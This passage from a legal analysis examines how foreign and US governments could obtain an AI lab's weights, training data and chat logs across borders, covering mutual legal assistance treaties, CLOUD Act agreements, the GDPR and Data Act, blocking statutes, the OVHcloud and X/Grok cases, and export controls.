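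Article 32 of the convention lets police in one member state take data stored in another if someone with lawful authority over the data agrees voluntarily. Lab A could therefore let French police copy its weights from Frankfurt without anyone asking Germany. But if the police had threatened Lab A with a fine, Germany could reasonably argue that the lab had not agreed voluntarily.

The Second Additional Protocol to the convention would let authorities ask a foreign provider directly for information that identifies a subscriber. It would also speed up government requests for traffic data, meaning records of when and where messages went. The protocol takes effect only after five ratifications. Serbia and Japan ratified it in 2023, but it did not reach five in the next two years. It would help police who have a suspicious prompt find out who wrote it, but it would not give them a direct way to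 demand prompts, let alone weights.

The UN General Assembly adopted a separate cybercrime convention in December 2024. Around 70 states, including China and Russia but not the United States, signed it after it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect and had almost none at the start of 2026. Its members would help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups fear that authoritarian governments will use it to pursue critics abroad, although it lets states refuse requests that would harm their essential interests.

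### The Paris investigation of X and Grok

The clearest recent test of mutual legal assistance against an AI company concerns X and its chatbot, Grok. In January 2025 a member of parliament and a senior official complained to the Paris prosecutor, alleging that someone was using X's algorithm for foreign interference (Paris prosecutor's office, 2025). In July the prosecutor asked the gendarmerie, a national police force, to investigate whether an organised group had tampered with a computer system and fraudulently extracted data from it.

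X said that the investigators then demanded live data on posts as well as its recommendation algorithm. According to ThePrint's *X says it won’t cooperate with ‘politically motivated’ French probe*, the prosecutors said that their request of 19 July covered only the algorithm and that they had offered X a secure channel for sharing it. By either account, the request resembled a demand for model weights more than most police requests do, because it sought a valuable company secret rather than one user's messages. X refused, and there is no public sign that France has obtained the algorithm.

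Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* that the case grew to include Grok after the chatbot questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz and made sexualised images of real people. According to the law firm DDG, police who searched X's Paris office in February 2026 wanted technical information on the algorithms and material on Grok. Prosecutors also summoned Elon Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on 20 April.

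The US Justice Department refused France's request for help investigating X, according to a two-page letter from its Office of International Affairs that the Wall Street Journal saw. Reuters dates the letter to Friday 17 April, while Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026) gives 18 April. The Paris prosecutors said they had no knowledge of it. But an official at xAI, which owns X, publicly thanked the Justice Department for rejecting the request, so there is little reason to doubt the refusal.

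The letter turned down several French requests, including attempts to compel interviews with Musk and other executives. US officials called the case "a politically charged criminal proceeding" and accused France of trying to regulate a forum for free expression contrary to the First Amendment. The published extracts don't cite a clause of the treaty between France and the United States. The objection fits best under the essential interests ground for refusal, which shows how flexible that ground is. The United States refused even though France was also investigating child abuse images, which are illegal in both countries.

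The letter suggests that a US administration may protect an AI company even when the foreign state wants much less than a model. It doesn't establish how the US government would answer a request for X's algorithm or Grok's weights, because none of the reports mentions one.

The French authorities had themselves tried to interest American officials in the case. In *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"*, Petrequin (2026) reports that the French told the Justice Department and the US financial regulator in March that someone might have staged the uproar over Grok's images to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing.

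Musk and Yaccarino did not attend their interviews, and the investigation continued without them. On 6 May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation into nine suspected offences. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) asked the judges to place both of them under formal investigation, along with X Corp, X AI and X.AI Holdings Corp. If they didn't appear, the judges could issue a warrant with the same effect. The judges had apparently not done so by late August, since *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reported that the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section was still calling for it in a forthcoming book.

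The US government has also supported X in another European dispute. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking EU transparency rules, and X and Musk asked an EU court to annul the decision. In September 2026 the US Department of Justice announced that the United States had applied to join the case on the side of X and Musk (*United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026).

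The refusal did not end the Paris case, because France could search X's office there, can prosecute people who ignore a summons, and can make travel risky for executives. Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, compares the summonses with the 2024 arrest in Paris of Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov. But these powers do not give France the files that X keeps only in the United States.

### What the executive agreements allow

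The SCA generally bars US providers from giving the contents of users' communications to foreign governments, even when the foreign order is lawful and the crime, suspect and victim are all foreign. Salgado told Congress that breaking such a prohibition can be a felony. Before 2018, a British detective investigating a British suspect who used an American email service had to go through the MLAT process to get the suspect's emails.

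The CLOUD Act lets the US government lift this prohibition for countries that meet standards on human rights, privacy and the rule of law. The agreement with Britain took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024. The agreements do not themselves require providers to comply. That duty comes from British or Australian law, so a provider outside both countries' jurisdiction may still decline.

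Both agreements limit what an order can do.

The provider must offer the public a way to communicate, or to store or process data. A cloud company clearly does, and a chatbot fits this definition better than it fits the SCA's, since it processes data for its users. The data must be the contents of communications, files that the provider stores or processes for a user, or records connected with them. Lab A's customer logs qualify. So would the weights that Lab A keeps with its cloud company, because Lab A is the cloud company's user. But when Lab A holds its own weights, it isn't storing or processing them for a user.

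The investigation must concern a serious crime, which the agreements define as one with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The order must also identify a specific person, account, device or similar target. British police could ask for one suspect's chats with Lab A's model, but not for every conversation about making explosives.

The issuing country must have an independent authority review the order, and the facts must justify the order. No American judge reviews it. A provider that thinks an order breaks the agreement can raise an objection with the government that issued it, and then with its own government. If the US government agrees with the provider, the agreement doesn't apply to that order.

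### Whether Britain or Australia could obtain a US lab's weights

Section 2523 of Title 18, the part of the CLOUD Act on executive agreements, bars the foreign government from intentionally targeting a US person or anyone located in the United States. It defines a US person to include any company incorporated there. On a straightforward reading, Britain and Australia therefore can't use their agreements to obtain the weights of Lab A, a Delaware company, whether they direct the order at Lab A itself or ask the cloud company for Lab A's account. The server's location in Frankfurt doesn't change this.

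Britain might instead target Lab A's London subsidiary, which isn't a US person because it is incorporated in Britain. But section 2523 also forbids targeting a non-US person outside the United States to obtain information about a US person, and Lab A could argue that its weights are such information. Britain might answer that a file of numbers isn't information about the company, but it would struggle to explain why it had chosen the subsidiary's account if it wasn't seeking the parent's property.

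The prohibition depends on who the target is, so British police could still obtain some weights. If a British suspect in London stole Lab A's weights and put them in an American cloud account, police could order the provider to hand over the account's contents, as long as their purpose was to investigate the thief. A French lab that rents servers from a US cloud company is neither a US person nor in the United States. If British police suspected it of a serious crime, the agreement would not rule out an order for its weights.

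A customised model is a harder case. If a British bank pays Lab A to adapt a model for its business, Lab A may hold the adapted weights on the bank's behalf. An order targeting the bank could then include those weights, which might contain most of what makes Lab A's original model valuable. Lab A would have good reason to object, and the US government could decide that the agreement didn't apply. A lab could reduce this risk by storing only the customer's changes in the customer's account and keeping the original model elsewhere.

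Section 2523 also doesn't protect Lab A from every British demand. The agreement lifts an American prohibition on disclosing users' communications, and Lab A doesn't need permission under the SCA to hand over its own files. If Britain had power over Lab A under another British law, it could issue an order without invoking the agreement. To resist that order, Lab A would have to rely on the limits of that law, US export controls or help from the US government.

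The same reasoning applies to American orders, but it restrains the United States much less, because Britain and Australia needed the agreements to reach American providers quickly and the United States didn't. An American order under the British agreement can't target a company registered in Britain, and the Australian agreement similarly protects Australian companies. A US prosecutor therefore couldn't use the British agreement to take a British lab's weights from a British cloud company. If the lab used a US cloud company, though, the prosecutor wouldn't need the agreement, because section 2713 already reaches data that US providers store abroad.

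### How the agreements have worked, and who may join

The US Justice Department told Congress in November 2024 that British authorities had sent American providers 20,142 requests under Britain's agreement with the United States in about two years. More than 99.8% of these were for intercepting communications as they happened, not for stored files. The United States had sent British providers 63 requests. People in Britain mostly use American services, which helps explain the imbalance.

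In June 2025, Salgado judged from providers' transparency reports that Australia had used its agreement much less. He added that the arrangement did not yet seem fully operational, but gave no figures for Australia.

Canada and the United States announced negotiations on a CLOUD Act agreement in March 2022. The EU received its mandate to negotiate in 2019, and its talks resumed in 2023 after a long pause. Salgado was still urging the US government to complete both agreements in June 2025, and no signed agreement with either is publicly known. An EU agreement is harder to design because the United States would have to decide whether each member state meets the CLOUD Act's standards, while the EU wants its members treated alike.

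As introduced in 2026, Canada's lawful access bill, Bill C-22, would let a judge authorise police to ask foreign providers for subscriber information and traffic data. It would also create a way to enforce similar foreign orders in Canada. These provisions would help Canada join the Second Additional Protocol and could support an agreement with the United States. They don't cover the contents of files, so they wouldn't give either country's police a new way to obtain weights.

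Other parts of the bill could complicate an agreement with the United States. They would let the Canadian government require service providers to build surveillance capabilities and to keep some metadata for up to a year. Salgado wants Congress to make such requirements count against a country when the US government decides whether it qualifies for an agreement. If Congress did so, Canada might have to choose between these powers and an agreement.

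### The dispute over wider agreements

Supporters argue that without an agreement, governments often resort to something worse than a slow request. Salgado, who handled government demands at Google for over 13 years, said that frustrated governments have threatened to make companies store data locally or have looked for weak points in the companies' networks. An agreement gives those governments a lawful route and, in return, requires them to meet standards on privacy and free speech. He and Matt Perault, who used to work at Meta, therefore proposed in 2024 that the United States sign more agreements and improve how it measures their success and detects abuse.

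This argument is convincing for the logs of ordinary suspects. A German detective with a German suspect shouldn't have to wait ten months because the suspect used an American chatbot. The argument is weaker for disputes with the companies. An agreement like Britain's wouldn't have let France target X, a US company, or obtain X's algorithm. The agreements also forbid orders that infringe free speech, and the US government complained that the Paris case did.

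The main objection is that a direct order removes a layer of oversight. US officials learn what a foreign government wants under an MLAT and can stop it, but under an executive agreement they may never hear of the order unless the provider objects. Salgado accepts this criticism and proposes that foreign governments notify the United States at the same time as the provider, perhaps with a short period for objections. That would slow the process somewhat, but much less than a return to MLATs.

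Critics also point out that the British agreement allows wiretaps without an American judge's approval, and that an order against a foreign suspect can capture Americans' messages. Andy Biggs, who objected to the British order to Apple, told the House Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee that if the agreement isn't working as intended, the United States should invoke its 30-day termination clause and renegotiate.

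Researchers at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies surveillance, warned in 2025 that an agreement with the United States could expose people in Canada to American orders without the protection of Canadian courts. They were most concerned about data on reproductive health care, which is legal in Canada but a crime in some US states. Chatbot logs make this concern more serious because people discuss their health with chatbots in detail.

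### The two routes for Lab A

The table compares the routes for a foreign government that wants Lab A's files from the United States.

| | MLAT request | Executive agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may ask | Criminal authorities of any state with a treaty | British and Australian authorities |
| What they can obtain | Evidence of a crime: usually logs, in principle weights | Data on a specific foreign user in a serious case, but not Lab A's own weights |
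| How long it takes | About ten months on average, on figures from 2013 | Days or weeks, by the British government's estimate |
| Who can refuse | The US Justice Department or a US judge | Lab A can object, and the US government can then block the order |

A foreign government can send an MLAT request to any state able to seize the files, not only the United States. Because Lab A also stores its weights in Germany and the UAE, other governments have two more options. Britain could ask Germany for the Frankfurt copy, and German prosecutors could obtain a search warrant for the servers if the request met German legal standards. The US government would have no formal right to veto this and might not know about it. Germany could refuse on grounds of security or essential interests, but it might not consider protecting an American company's weights to be one of its own interests.

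The route is faster within the EU. Most members use the European Investigation Order, a standard form that a judge in one country uses to ask another country to gather evidence. The receiving country normally has 30 days to accept it and another 90 to carry it out. A French judge investigating Lab A could therefore have the Frankfurt disks seized in about four months, compared with ten for an answer from Washington. The e-Evidence Regulation would be faster still if the judge could properly use it to go straight to the cloud company. In either case, France might still need Lab A's encryption keys.

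US investigators would find it harder to obtain the UAE copy through a request to the government there. The United States and the UAE signed an MLAT in February 2022, but a prosecutor would need to confirm that it is in force before relying on it. Without a treaty in force, an American court can send a letter rogatory, a formal request to a foreign court that is usually sent through diplomats. The UAE would have no duty to answer it. US prosecutors would therefore do better to order Lab A to retrieve the copy.

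## Laws that forbid a company to comply

An order that a company receives in one country may be illegal to obey in another. A blocking statute is a law that forbids people or companies to comply with certain foreign laws or orders. Some of these laws are aimed at foreign courts, and others are single articles in a privacy or data law. Most apply only to some kinds of data or company, so before relying on one, a lab needs to check whether it covers both the lab and the data in question.

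### The EU Blocking Statute

The European Union's Blocking Statute, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), does not protect a company against a US demand for AI files. It applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex, all of which are US measures on Cuba and Iran. The European Commission's *What is the blocking statute?* describes the current list in the same way. The list does not include the CLOUD Act, the Stored Communications Act, the Defense Production Act or Section 702 of FISA.

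The statute forbids EU companies to comply with the laws it lists, even if a foreign court asks them to. Courts in the EU may not enforce foreign rulings based on those laws, and a company that loses money because of them can sue whoever caused the loss. A company that would suffer serious damage by disobeying a listed law can ask the Commission for permission to comply. Each member state sets its own penalties for violations, and Germany's maximum fine is €500,000.

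In the leading case, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of an Iranian bank's German branch in 2018, after the United States reimposed sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that a company may not cancel contracts to comply with listed sanctions, even if no US official has told it to. A German court could therefore undo the cancellation, but it first had to consider whether doing so would cost the company too much.

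The Commission could add the CLOUD Act to the annex unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments objected. When the Commission considered amending the statute in 2021, it was concerned with sanctions. No formal proposal to add the CLOUD Act is publicly known.

Adding it would also have a limited effect. The statute binds companies incorporated in the EU, so Lab A and the US parent of its cloud company would still be free to obey an American court. The statute would bar the cloud company's German subsidiary from obeying, but that matters only if the parent needs the subsidiary's help to reach the file.

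### Article 48 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is a more serious obstacle. Article 48 covers foreign court rulings and official decisions that require a company to transfer or disclose personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. EU countries may recognise or enforce such an order only if it is based on an international agreement, such as an MLAT.

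The article isn't a complete ban, because it leaves open "other grounds for transfer". The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, finalised guidelines on this exception in June 2025. Under these, a company needs a legal basis for disclosing the data and a separate ground for sending them out of the EU, and a foreign order alone provides neither. When the Board examined the CLOUD Act in 2019, the main exception it identified was an emergency that threatened someone's life.

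A lab that breaks the transfer rules can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a lab with $30 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $1.2 billion, which is more than the maximum under the AI Act for refusing the Commission access to a model.

The GDPR clearly covers chat logs. If a US court orders Lab A to produce a German user's chats and Lab A's European subsidiary holds them, the subsidiary can't avoid the GDPR by sending them to Lab A first. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines treat that step as a transfer that must meet the usual conditions.

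Article 48 protects logs much less once they have left Europe. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025, lets American companies that sign up receive personal data from the EU and disclose it where a court order requires it. If Lab A copies its European logs to Virginia every night, the FBI can ask for that copy.

Training data are harder to sort, because a collection of web pages contains millions of names mixed with text that identifies no one. Lab A could argue that it can't separate the two and that Article 48 therefore protects the whole collection. An American judge would probably respond by narrowing the demand to the files that matter to the case.

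### Whether weights contain personal data

Article 48 protects weights only if they contain personal data, and European regulators have disagreed about whether they do. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in July 2024 that a large language model doesn't store personal data, because training breaks text into fragments and turns them into numbers about how the fragments relate to one another, and no record of any person survives. On this view, training a model on personal data may still break the law, and so may the model's answers, but keeping a copy of the weights does not involve personal data.

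In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board said that models trained on personal data cannot all be presumed anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case. Such a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the personal data from it or that a user could obtain them through prompts, even by accident. Regulators must consider every method that the lab or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

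The evidence supports the Board's caution. In 2021 a team led by Nicholas Carlini recovered more than 600 passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses. Judges in copyright cases have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. In November 2025 a London judge decided that the weights of an image generator were not a copy of the pictures used to train it, but a week later a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had stored the lyrics of nine German songs.

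A model might pass the Board's test while the lab keeps the weights, but fail it once a government demands a copy. The lab can make personal data hard to obtain through its chatbot by filtering the answers, but someone who has the weights can remove the filters and try extraction methods that need access to the model's internal calculations.

A later ruling may weaken the lab's argument. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data can be personal data for a company that can identify the people in it but not for a recipient that can't. A government could argue that it has no realistic way to identify anyone from a trillion model weights. But the court also said that the company handing over the data must judge its duties from its own position, and Lab A knows what data it trained the model on.

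For now, a lab can plausibly claim that its weights contain personal data, but an American judge may doubt this because labs have spent years telling European regulators that their weights contain none. If Lab A had written to Hamburg's data protection commissioner that its model was anonymous, prosecutors would quote the letter to rebut the lab's claim.

### Article 32 of the Data Act

If weights aren't personal data, they come under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. Article 32 binds "providers of data processing services", which broadly means cloud companies. They must take adequate technical, organisational and legal measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would conflict with EU or member state law, and they must describe those measures on their websites.

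The Data Act forbids a company to comply only if doing so would create a real conflict with another law. Its introductory text gives trade secrets, intellectual property and national security as examples. Weights held for a customer are very likely the customer's trade secret, so a cloud company that gave them to a foreign state without permission could easily break German law.

As with the GDPR, a foreign order is enforceable if it rests on an international agreement. Without one, a cloud company that faces a conflict may hand over the data only if the foreign legal system meets three conditions:

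- It must require the order to give reasons, to be proportionate and to be specific, for example by naming a suspect or an offence.
- A court there must be able to review the company's objection.
- That court must have the power to take account of the interests that EU or national law protects.

An SCA warrant would probably pass. It names an offence, a judge has found probable cause, the provider can ask the court to cancel it, and American courts can weigh foreign law. A grand jury subpoena is less likely to pass, since it normally gives no reasons and no judge has seen it. A secret directive under Section 702 would have trouble meeting the first condition, as would an order under the Defense Production Act, which involves no suspect.

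The cloud company can ask a national authority whether the conditions are met, and must ask if it thinks the demand could affect the defence or national security of the EU or a member state. It may refuse the demand if the authority says they aren't or doesn't reply within a month. If it complies, it must hand over only the minimum that a reasonable reading of the request allows. It must also tell the customer beforehand, unless the demand is for law enforcement and secrecy is needed to protect the investigation.

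However, Article 32 has an important gap for AI labs. It binds the cloud company, and Lab A is that company's customer. A lab that downloads its own weights because an American court ordered it to isn't acting as a provider of data processing services. The article might stop the US government from getting the weights from the cloud company without the lab's knowledge, but it doesn't stop the government from ordering the lab to hand them over.

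### France's 1968 law

France has had its own blocking statute since 1968. It forbids people to request or hand over economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, unless they go through a treaty or similar channel. A separate provision forbids disclosing information to a foreign authority if doing so would harm French sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. Weights are technical information, so the statute would cover an American subpoena for the unpublished weights of Mistral, the leading French lab.

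The penalties are small. An individual risks six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, and a company risks €90,000. The only well-known conviction dates from 2007, when France's highest court upheld a €10,000 fine on a lawyer who had tried to get information from a former insurance executive for a case in California.

In 2022, the French government tried to make the law more credible by requiring companies to report foreign demands to SISSE, an economic security office in the economy ministry. SISSE gives an official opinion within a month, which the company can show a foreign judge instead of its own lawyer's view of French law.

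### China's approval rule

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in the country to foreign courts or police without official approval. The ban is broader than the French law and carries heavier penalties. The Chinese law defines data as any record of information, so weights, training data and logs all qualify. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000). If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan and the company can lose its licence. The managers responsible can also be fined. The Personal Information Protection Law has an equivalent rule for personal data, and a 2018 law on judicial assistance bars people in China from giving evidence to foreign criminal investigators without approval.

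State Council rules on foreign intellectual property disputes, in force since May 2025, restate that these approval requirements apply to evidence for foreign lawsuits. The requirements would matter if an American lab sued a Chinese one for copying its model and requested the weights as evidence. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised fines for poor security but did not change the approval rule.

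Article 36 covers only data stored in China, so it doesn't cover a copy of the weights that a Chinese lab keeps on rented servers in Frankfurt. It also has no practical effect on weights that the lab has already published.

### The American ban on disclosure

The United States also has a strong blocking rule, section 2702 of the SCA, although Americans rarely call it one. With a few exceptions, it forbids providers to disclose the contents of users' data to anyone, not only to foreign governments. The British and Australian agreements partly lift this ban.

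The Stored Communications Act (SCA) is less strict about customer records other than the contents of communications. It restricts a provider from giving these records to a "governmental entity", which it defines as an American agency. A US lab may therefore choose to give French police a user's name and login times, but not the user's prompts if they count as contents.

The ban could also protect weights. If German prosecutors ordered the US cloud company to produce Lab A's files, and the files counted as a customer's contents, the company would break American law by obeying unless Lab A consented.

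The EU's e-Evidence Regulation gives a provider ten days to object that an order conflicts with a foreign law. If the authority that issued the order still wants to enforce it, a court in that authority's country weighs the interests on both sides and decides. DFRLab's *Sovereignty without borders* (2026) says technical fixes can't resolve the conflict between American blocking laws and European production orders. Resolving it would take an EU-US agreement under the CLOUD Act, which DFRLab thinks is unlikely while political relations are frozen.

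The SCA restricts defence lawyers as well as foreign police. According to Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Data Privacy*, courts have read it as barring defence lawyers from subpoenaing the contents of other people's communications from technology companies, even to prove a client's innocence. Defence lawyers also can't use most evidence treaties. An engineer accused of stealing weights might therefore be unable to get chat logs from abroad that prosecutors could obtain within weeks.

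### The CLOUD Act motion

Congress expected that orders for data abroad would sometimes break foreign law. Section 2703(h) of the SCA lets a provider ask a court to cancel or change an order for contents. The provider normally has 14 days from receiving the order, and must reasonably believe that:

- the customer is not a US person and doesn't live in the United States; and
- disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government".

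A government qualifies only if it has an executive agreement in force and gives American providers a similar right to object. Germany, France and the EU have no such agreement, so even a clear GDPR violation can't support a motion under this section.

If the motion is available, the judge can grant it only after finding that disclosure would break the foreign law and that the interests of justice favour the provider. Under the statute, the judge weighs each country's interests, the likely penalties, the customer's and provider's links to the United States, the importance of the data, and whether investigators could get them in time by another route. While the motion is pending, the provider must preserve the data but usually doesn't have to produce them.

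*Legal Access to the Global Cloud* predicted in 2018 that the CLOUD Act would collide with the GDPR and that much would depend on how courts did this weighing. Courts have hardly had to do it so far. The law firm CMS, in its guide *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, says it knows of no cloud provider that has tested the question in court. CMS thinks this is because US prosecutors have avoided European companies' data, and notes that they need approval from the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs before seeking data held abroad.

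The companies' own figures fit that explanation. In the second half of 2024, Microsoft received 173 requests from law enforcement worldwide for business customers' cloud data. CMS reports that Microsoft gave US authorities content stored abroad for only five foreign business customers, none of them in the EU or its close trading partners. Amazon says its cloud business has made no such disclosures since the company began counting them in 2020. These figures exclude consumers, who are more typical chatbot users, and orders that the companies are not allowed to reveal.

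### Comity, and how often foreign bans succeed

When section 2703(h) doesn't apply, a company has to rely on comity, under which a court weighs another country's interests before enforcing an order that conflicts with that country's law. Judges developed this practice themselves, and the CLOUD Act preserves it.

The leading decision is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987). Two French state-owned companies had built a plane that crashed in Iowa, and the people suing them wanted documents from France. The companies pointed to the 1968 law. The US Supreme Court held that a foreign ban doesn't take away an American court's power to order a party to produce evidence. A judge should instead consider:

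- how important the documents are to the case;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the information originated in the United States;
- whether there is another way to get it; and
- which country's interests would suffer more.

Many courts also consider how much hardship the company would face abroad and whether it has acted in good faith. *Aérospatiale* was a civil case, but courts weigh much the same factors when a grand jury subpoenas files.

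Companies usually lose when they argue in American courts that foreign law forbids them to comply. The Bank of Nova Scotia lost twice in the 1980s despite Caribbean secrecy laws. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had refused to hand over records for an investigation of North Korean sanctions evasion. China's government had asked the United States to seek the records through the two countries' legal assistance agreement, but the judges accepted that such requests had produced little in the past. Geoffrey Sant, a New York lawyer who collected such rulings, found in 2015 that American courts had become much more willing to order companies to break foreign law.

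A 2022 case in California is closer to AI. Cadence, which makes chip design software, accused the Chinese company Syntronic of using pirated copies. Syntronic said that China's privacy law prevented it from sending its computers to the United States for inspection. The judge ruled that an exception in that law covered legal duties under American as well as Chinese law, and ordered Syntronic to send the computers.

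US courts sometimes excuse a company from handing over information when a foreign law forbids it. In 1983 an appeals court in Chicago refused to make a bank give the US tax authorities records from its Athens branch, because its Greek employees could have gone to prison. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* cites a 1995 case in which the Texas Supreme Court let Volkswagen withhold its internal phone book, which German privacy law covered. The plaintiffs could get most of what they needed elsewhere.

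No complete count of these disputes exists, partly because courts often seal those involving grand juries. But a ban on complying seems to have a real chance of blocking a demand only when the foreign state punishes violations and investigators have another good way to get what they need. This weakens the position of anyone who relies on the French law, which is severely worded but has led to almost no convictions.

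### The Canadian order to OVHcloud

The fullest recent test of a blocking statute involves the French cloud company OVHcloud and a Canadian court. Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty* says the company presents itself as a protector of European data. In April 2024 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police obtained an order against the French parent and its Canadian subsidiary as part of a national security investigation. The police sought account details and metadata linked to four IP addresses on servers in France, Britain and Australia, but not the contents of any communication.

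France's SISSE warned in two letters that handing the data directly to the police would be illegal, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*, which draws on court documents the outlet obtained. But the French justice ministry promised to speed up a formal request. OVH had already preserved the data, so the police could have obtained it through that request without anyone breaking French law.

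In September 2025 Judge Heather Perkins-McVey of the Ontario Court of Justice nevertheless upheld the order against both companies. *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a blog post by a Canadian lawyer who handles police demands for data, sets out the reasoning:

1. The Canadian subsidiary had possession or control of the data, partly because it had helped police with a German server before.
2. The court had authority over the French parent because the group had a "virtual presence" in Canada. It ran data centres there, and its website presented a single global business.
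3. The French law applied, but France rarely enforced it, so there was no real risk of prosecution.
4. The police could choose between a treaty request and a production order.
5. Canada's interest in national security outweighed comity.

The idea of a virtual presence comes from earlier cases. In *Brecknell* (2018), a British Columbia court allowed an order against the American website Craigslist, which has no offices in Canada. Alberta's highest court followed *Brecknell* in *Love*, and Mostowfi (2023) notes that the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear an appeal.

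The blog post argues that these cases were a poor guide because Craigslist had said it would comply with an order and Facebook had already complied in *Love*, whereas OVH refused from the start. It also objects that a subsidiary doesn't control its parent, and that treating past help as proof of control will discourage other subsidiaries from helping. Both objections are strong, especially the second. heise online reports that the Canadian subsidiary had no technical access to the data in Europe.

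The judge's third point is harder to fault as a prediction, although *What digital sovereignty?* treats it as the most troubling. France has almost never prosecuted anyone under the 1968 law, and it would be surprising if it started with a company that had asked for its help and resisted for two years. But if a court discounts laws that other countries seldom enforce, it gives those countries a reason to start prosecuting.

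OVH asked a higher court in Ontario to review the ruling before the deadline of 27 October 2025. No decision on that request is publicly known. On 31 July 2026 OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canada had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstructing justice. OVHcloud said it would contest the charges and that France could still process a formal request within weeks. A company that fails to comply without a "lawful excuse" can be fined up to C$250,000, so a Canadian court may have to decide whether French law counts as such an excuse.

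The dispute could also end through diplomacy. In *What If the U.S. Demanded This?*, Geist (2026) examines the conditions behind Canada's closer digital ties with the EU by imagining that the United States had asked for them. One condition is that Canadian police and security agencies would not use powers over cloud providers that conflict with the other side's data access rules. A similar commitment to the EU would help OVH more than the 1968 law has.

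OVH's case was unusually strong because it involved an innocent company, a friendly government, letters from a ministry and an offer of quick delivery. OVH still lost the first ruling and then faced charges. A lab resisting an American order for its own weights would have a weaker case on almost every point.

### A US order for the Frankfurt copy

Suppose the grand jury in the stolen-weights case subpoenas Lab A for the copy in Frankfurt. Lab A's lawyers look for a European law that forbids the company to comply.

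1. **EU Blocking Statute.** It doesn't apply. No US law on evidence is in the annex, and Lab A isn't an EU company.
2. **GDPR.** Lab A can argue that the weights contain personal data, and it may be right under the European Data Protection Board's test. It would need evidence, such as an experiment in which its own staff extracted real people's details from the model. Even then, Lab A would be fetching its own file from a cloud company that stores it on Lab A's behalf, and the EU's standard contract terms for returning data to a customer abroad are fairly light.
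3. **Data Act.** Article 32 binds the cloud company. Lab A can't use it to avoid producing its own file.
4. **Other bans.** The French law doesn't apply unless Lab A needs someone in France to obtain or send the file. China's doesn't, because the file isn't in China. Section 2702 limits disclosure to foreign governments and private parties, and has nothing to say about a lab's own weights.
5. **Section 2703(h).** Lab A can't file the motion, because a grand jury subpoena for a company's own files isn't an SCA order for a customer's data. The EU has no executive agreement, and Lab A is a US person in any case.
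6. **Comity.** The file is central to the investigation, and the request could hardly be more specific. If Lab A trained the model in the United States, the information originated there too. Germany has little interest in protecting a Delaware company's property from a Delaware company's own government. Lab A's best argument is still about the form of access, not about German law.

The judge would almost certainly enforce the subpoena. A German regulator might open an inquiry afterwards, but the company would struggle to persuade an American court that a large fine was likely, because no European regulator is known to have fined a company for obeying a US criminal order.

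The cloud company would have more grounds to object if prosecutors went to it instead. Its German subsidiary would have to consider Article 32 and might ask the German authorities for an opinion. If prosecutors had a warrant, the three conditions would probably be met and the subsidiary could hand over the file. If they had only a subpoena, it could reasonably refuse. The American parent could still face contempt fines if it could download the file itself. Encryption might protect Lab A better than either law.

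The US government would find it hardest to compel disclosure of a German user's chat logs stored in Frankfurt. The GDPR clearly applies, Germany has a real interest in its residents' privacy, and a treaty request could produce the same logs. If an EU-US agreement were in force, the provider could also file a motion under section 2703(h), because the user isn't a US person. Without an agreement, the provider would have to rely on comity, and prosecutors in a serious case would still be more likely to win than lose.

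## Export controls on handing weights to a foreign government

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods, software or technology to a foreign country or person. Governments use them mainly to keep military technology from rivals. They can also work like a blocking statute, because the US rules have no general exception for transfers ordered by a foreign court or regulator. If Lab A's weights need a licence and Lab A doesn't have one, handing them to a foreign government breaks US law, even if the foreign order is lawful.

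As of December 2026, most transfers of weights don't need a US licence. But the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company within hours, as it did to Anthropic in June.

### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most civilian technology. These rules follow American technology abroad. If Lab A trained its model in the United States, they still apply to the copies in Frankfurt and the UAE. They cover four kinds of event:

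- An export sends an item out of the United States, including over the internet. Lab A's original uploads to Frankfurt and the UAE could both qualify.
- A re-export sends the item from one foreign country to another. Lab A would re-export the Frankfurt copy by delivering it to Brussels.
- An in-country transfer changes who uses the item, or for what, within one foreign country. Handing the Frankfurt copy to a German ministry is an in-country transfer, and so is handing the UAE copy to the Emirati government.
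- A release lets a foreign person inspect technology or source code in a way that reveals it. A release inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. If Lab A showed its source code to a French official in Frankfurt, that would be a deemed re-export to France.

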